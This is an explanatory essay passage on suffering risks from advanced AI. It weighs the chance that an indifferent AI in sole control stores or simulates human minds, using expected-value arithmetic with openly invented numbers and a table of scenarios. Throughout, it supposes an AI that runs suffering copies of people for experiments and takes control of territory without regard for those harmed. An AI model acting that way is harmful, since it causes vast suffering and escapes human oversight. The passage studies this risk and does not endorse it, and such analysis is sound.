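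But an AI that wanted an adequate model using as little computation as possible would not check whether the model could suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that the simpler the processes capable of suffering, the more of them an uncaring AI would be likely to create by accident. If suffering requires something special, such as the kind of self-model that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, accidental suffering would be less common. Models that use little computation may also fail in unfamiliar situations, so an AI might use them for ordinary life and save its detailed simulations for wars and disasters, when people suffer most.

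Experiments also end once the AI has learned enough. This limits how long the suffering lasts in outside time, but the total could still be large. If an AI ran 10,000 copies of each person through ten years of experience, the copies would live through 100,000 years per person. If all the copies ran in parallel at a thousand times the speed of a brain, this would take less than four days.

Running a human mind would not necessarily make it miserable. Sotala and Gloor discuss a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than outsiders might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her surviving son. This evidence suggests that if an AI replayed human history, many of the people in it would be glad to be alive. Sotala and Gloor caution that the study mainly measured life satisfaction, which is different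 from an absence of painful feelings. The finding also would not apply to minds that the AI had chosen to frighten or isolate.

A broader argument is that the future will probably contain more happiness than suffering, because hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Carl Shulman, whom Sotala and Gloor also discuss, thinks that even a weak bias towards kindness could lead powerful civilisations to create more pleasure than pain. An indifferent AI in sole control would have no such bias, and nobody else in its territory could make up for any suffering it caused.

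### Likely neglect, large expected harm

It can be true both that an AI would probably just store human minds and that most of the suffering to expect comes from the unlikely cases in which it uses them. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that in 99% of the futures in which an AI keeps human minds, it stores them and never runs them. In the other 1%, it runs 10,000 copies of each person, and every copy suffers. The expected number of suffering lives per person is

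0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

Probably nothing will happen to the stored minds, but the expected amount of suffering is 100 lives' worth for each person stored.

Neglect could hardly change that average. Even if the AI ran one neglected, miserable copy of each person in all of the other 99%, those copies would add only 0.99 of a life to it.

Halving the 1% has the same effect in this calculation as halving the 10,000, but the number of suffering minds matters most because it is much more uncertain. Estimates of the chance of harmful use might range from 0.1% to 10%, a factor of 100. The number of minds could be zero or many thousands per person, depending on how much detail the AI needs. The 9,600 replayed histories show the range if the chance stays at 1% and every mind simulated in detail suffers.

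| What the AI simulates in detail | Detailed minds per person now alive | Expected suffering lives per person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| The thousand people closest to each AI project | About 0.001 | About 0.00001 |
| Everyone | 9,600 | 96 |

Most of these minds would not be copies of anyone now alive, and few would live a whole life in the simulation. Still, the expected harm is zero in the first row and differs by a factor of several million between the second and third. A 5% chance that the AI neglects one miserable running copy of each person gives an expected 0.05 suffering lives per person. If the chance of harmful use is 1%, such use causes more expected harm than neglect only if the AI runs more than five suffering minds per person.

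Counting lives also ignores how long they last. If the 10,000 copies each suffer for ten years, a 1% chance of that outcome gives an expected 1,000 years of suffering per person. A 5% chance of one neglected emulation gives the same total if the emulation runs for 20,000 years. If neglected minds might run for millions of years, neglect could cause more expected suffering, in addition to being more likely.

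There are no good estimates to replace the invented 1%. DiGiovanni, in his guide to s-risks, thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours guesses the same, but says it is hard to know because fewer than 50 people work explicitly on reducing these risks. Baumann gives no probabilities, and suspects that all the examples anyone can list may account for only a small part of the danger.
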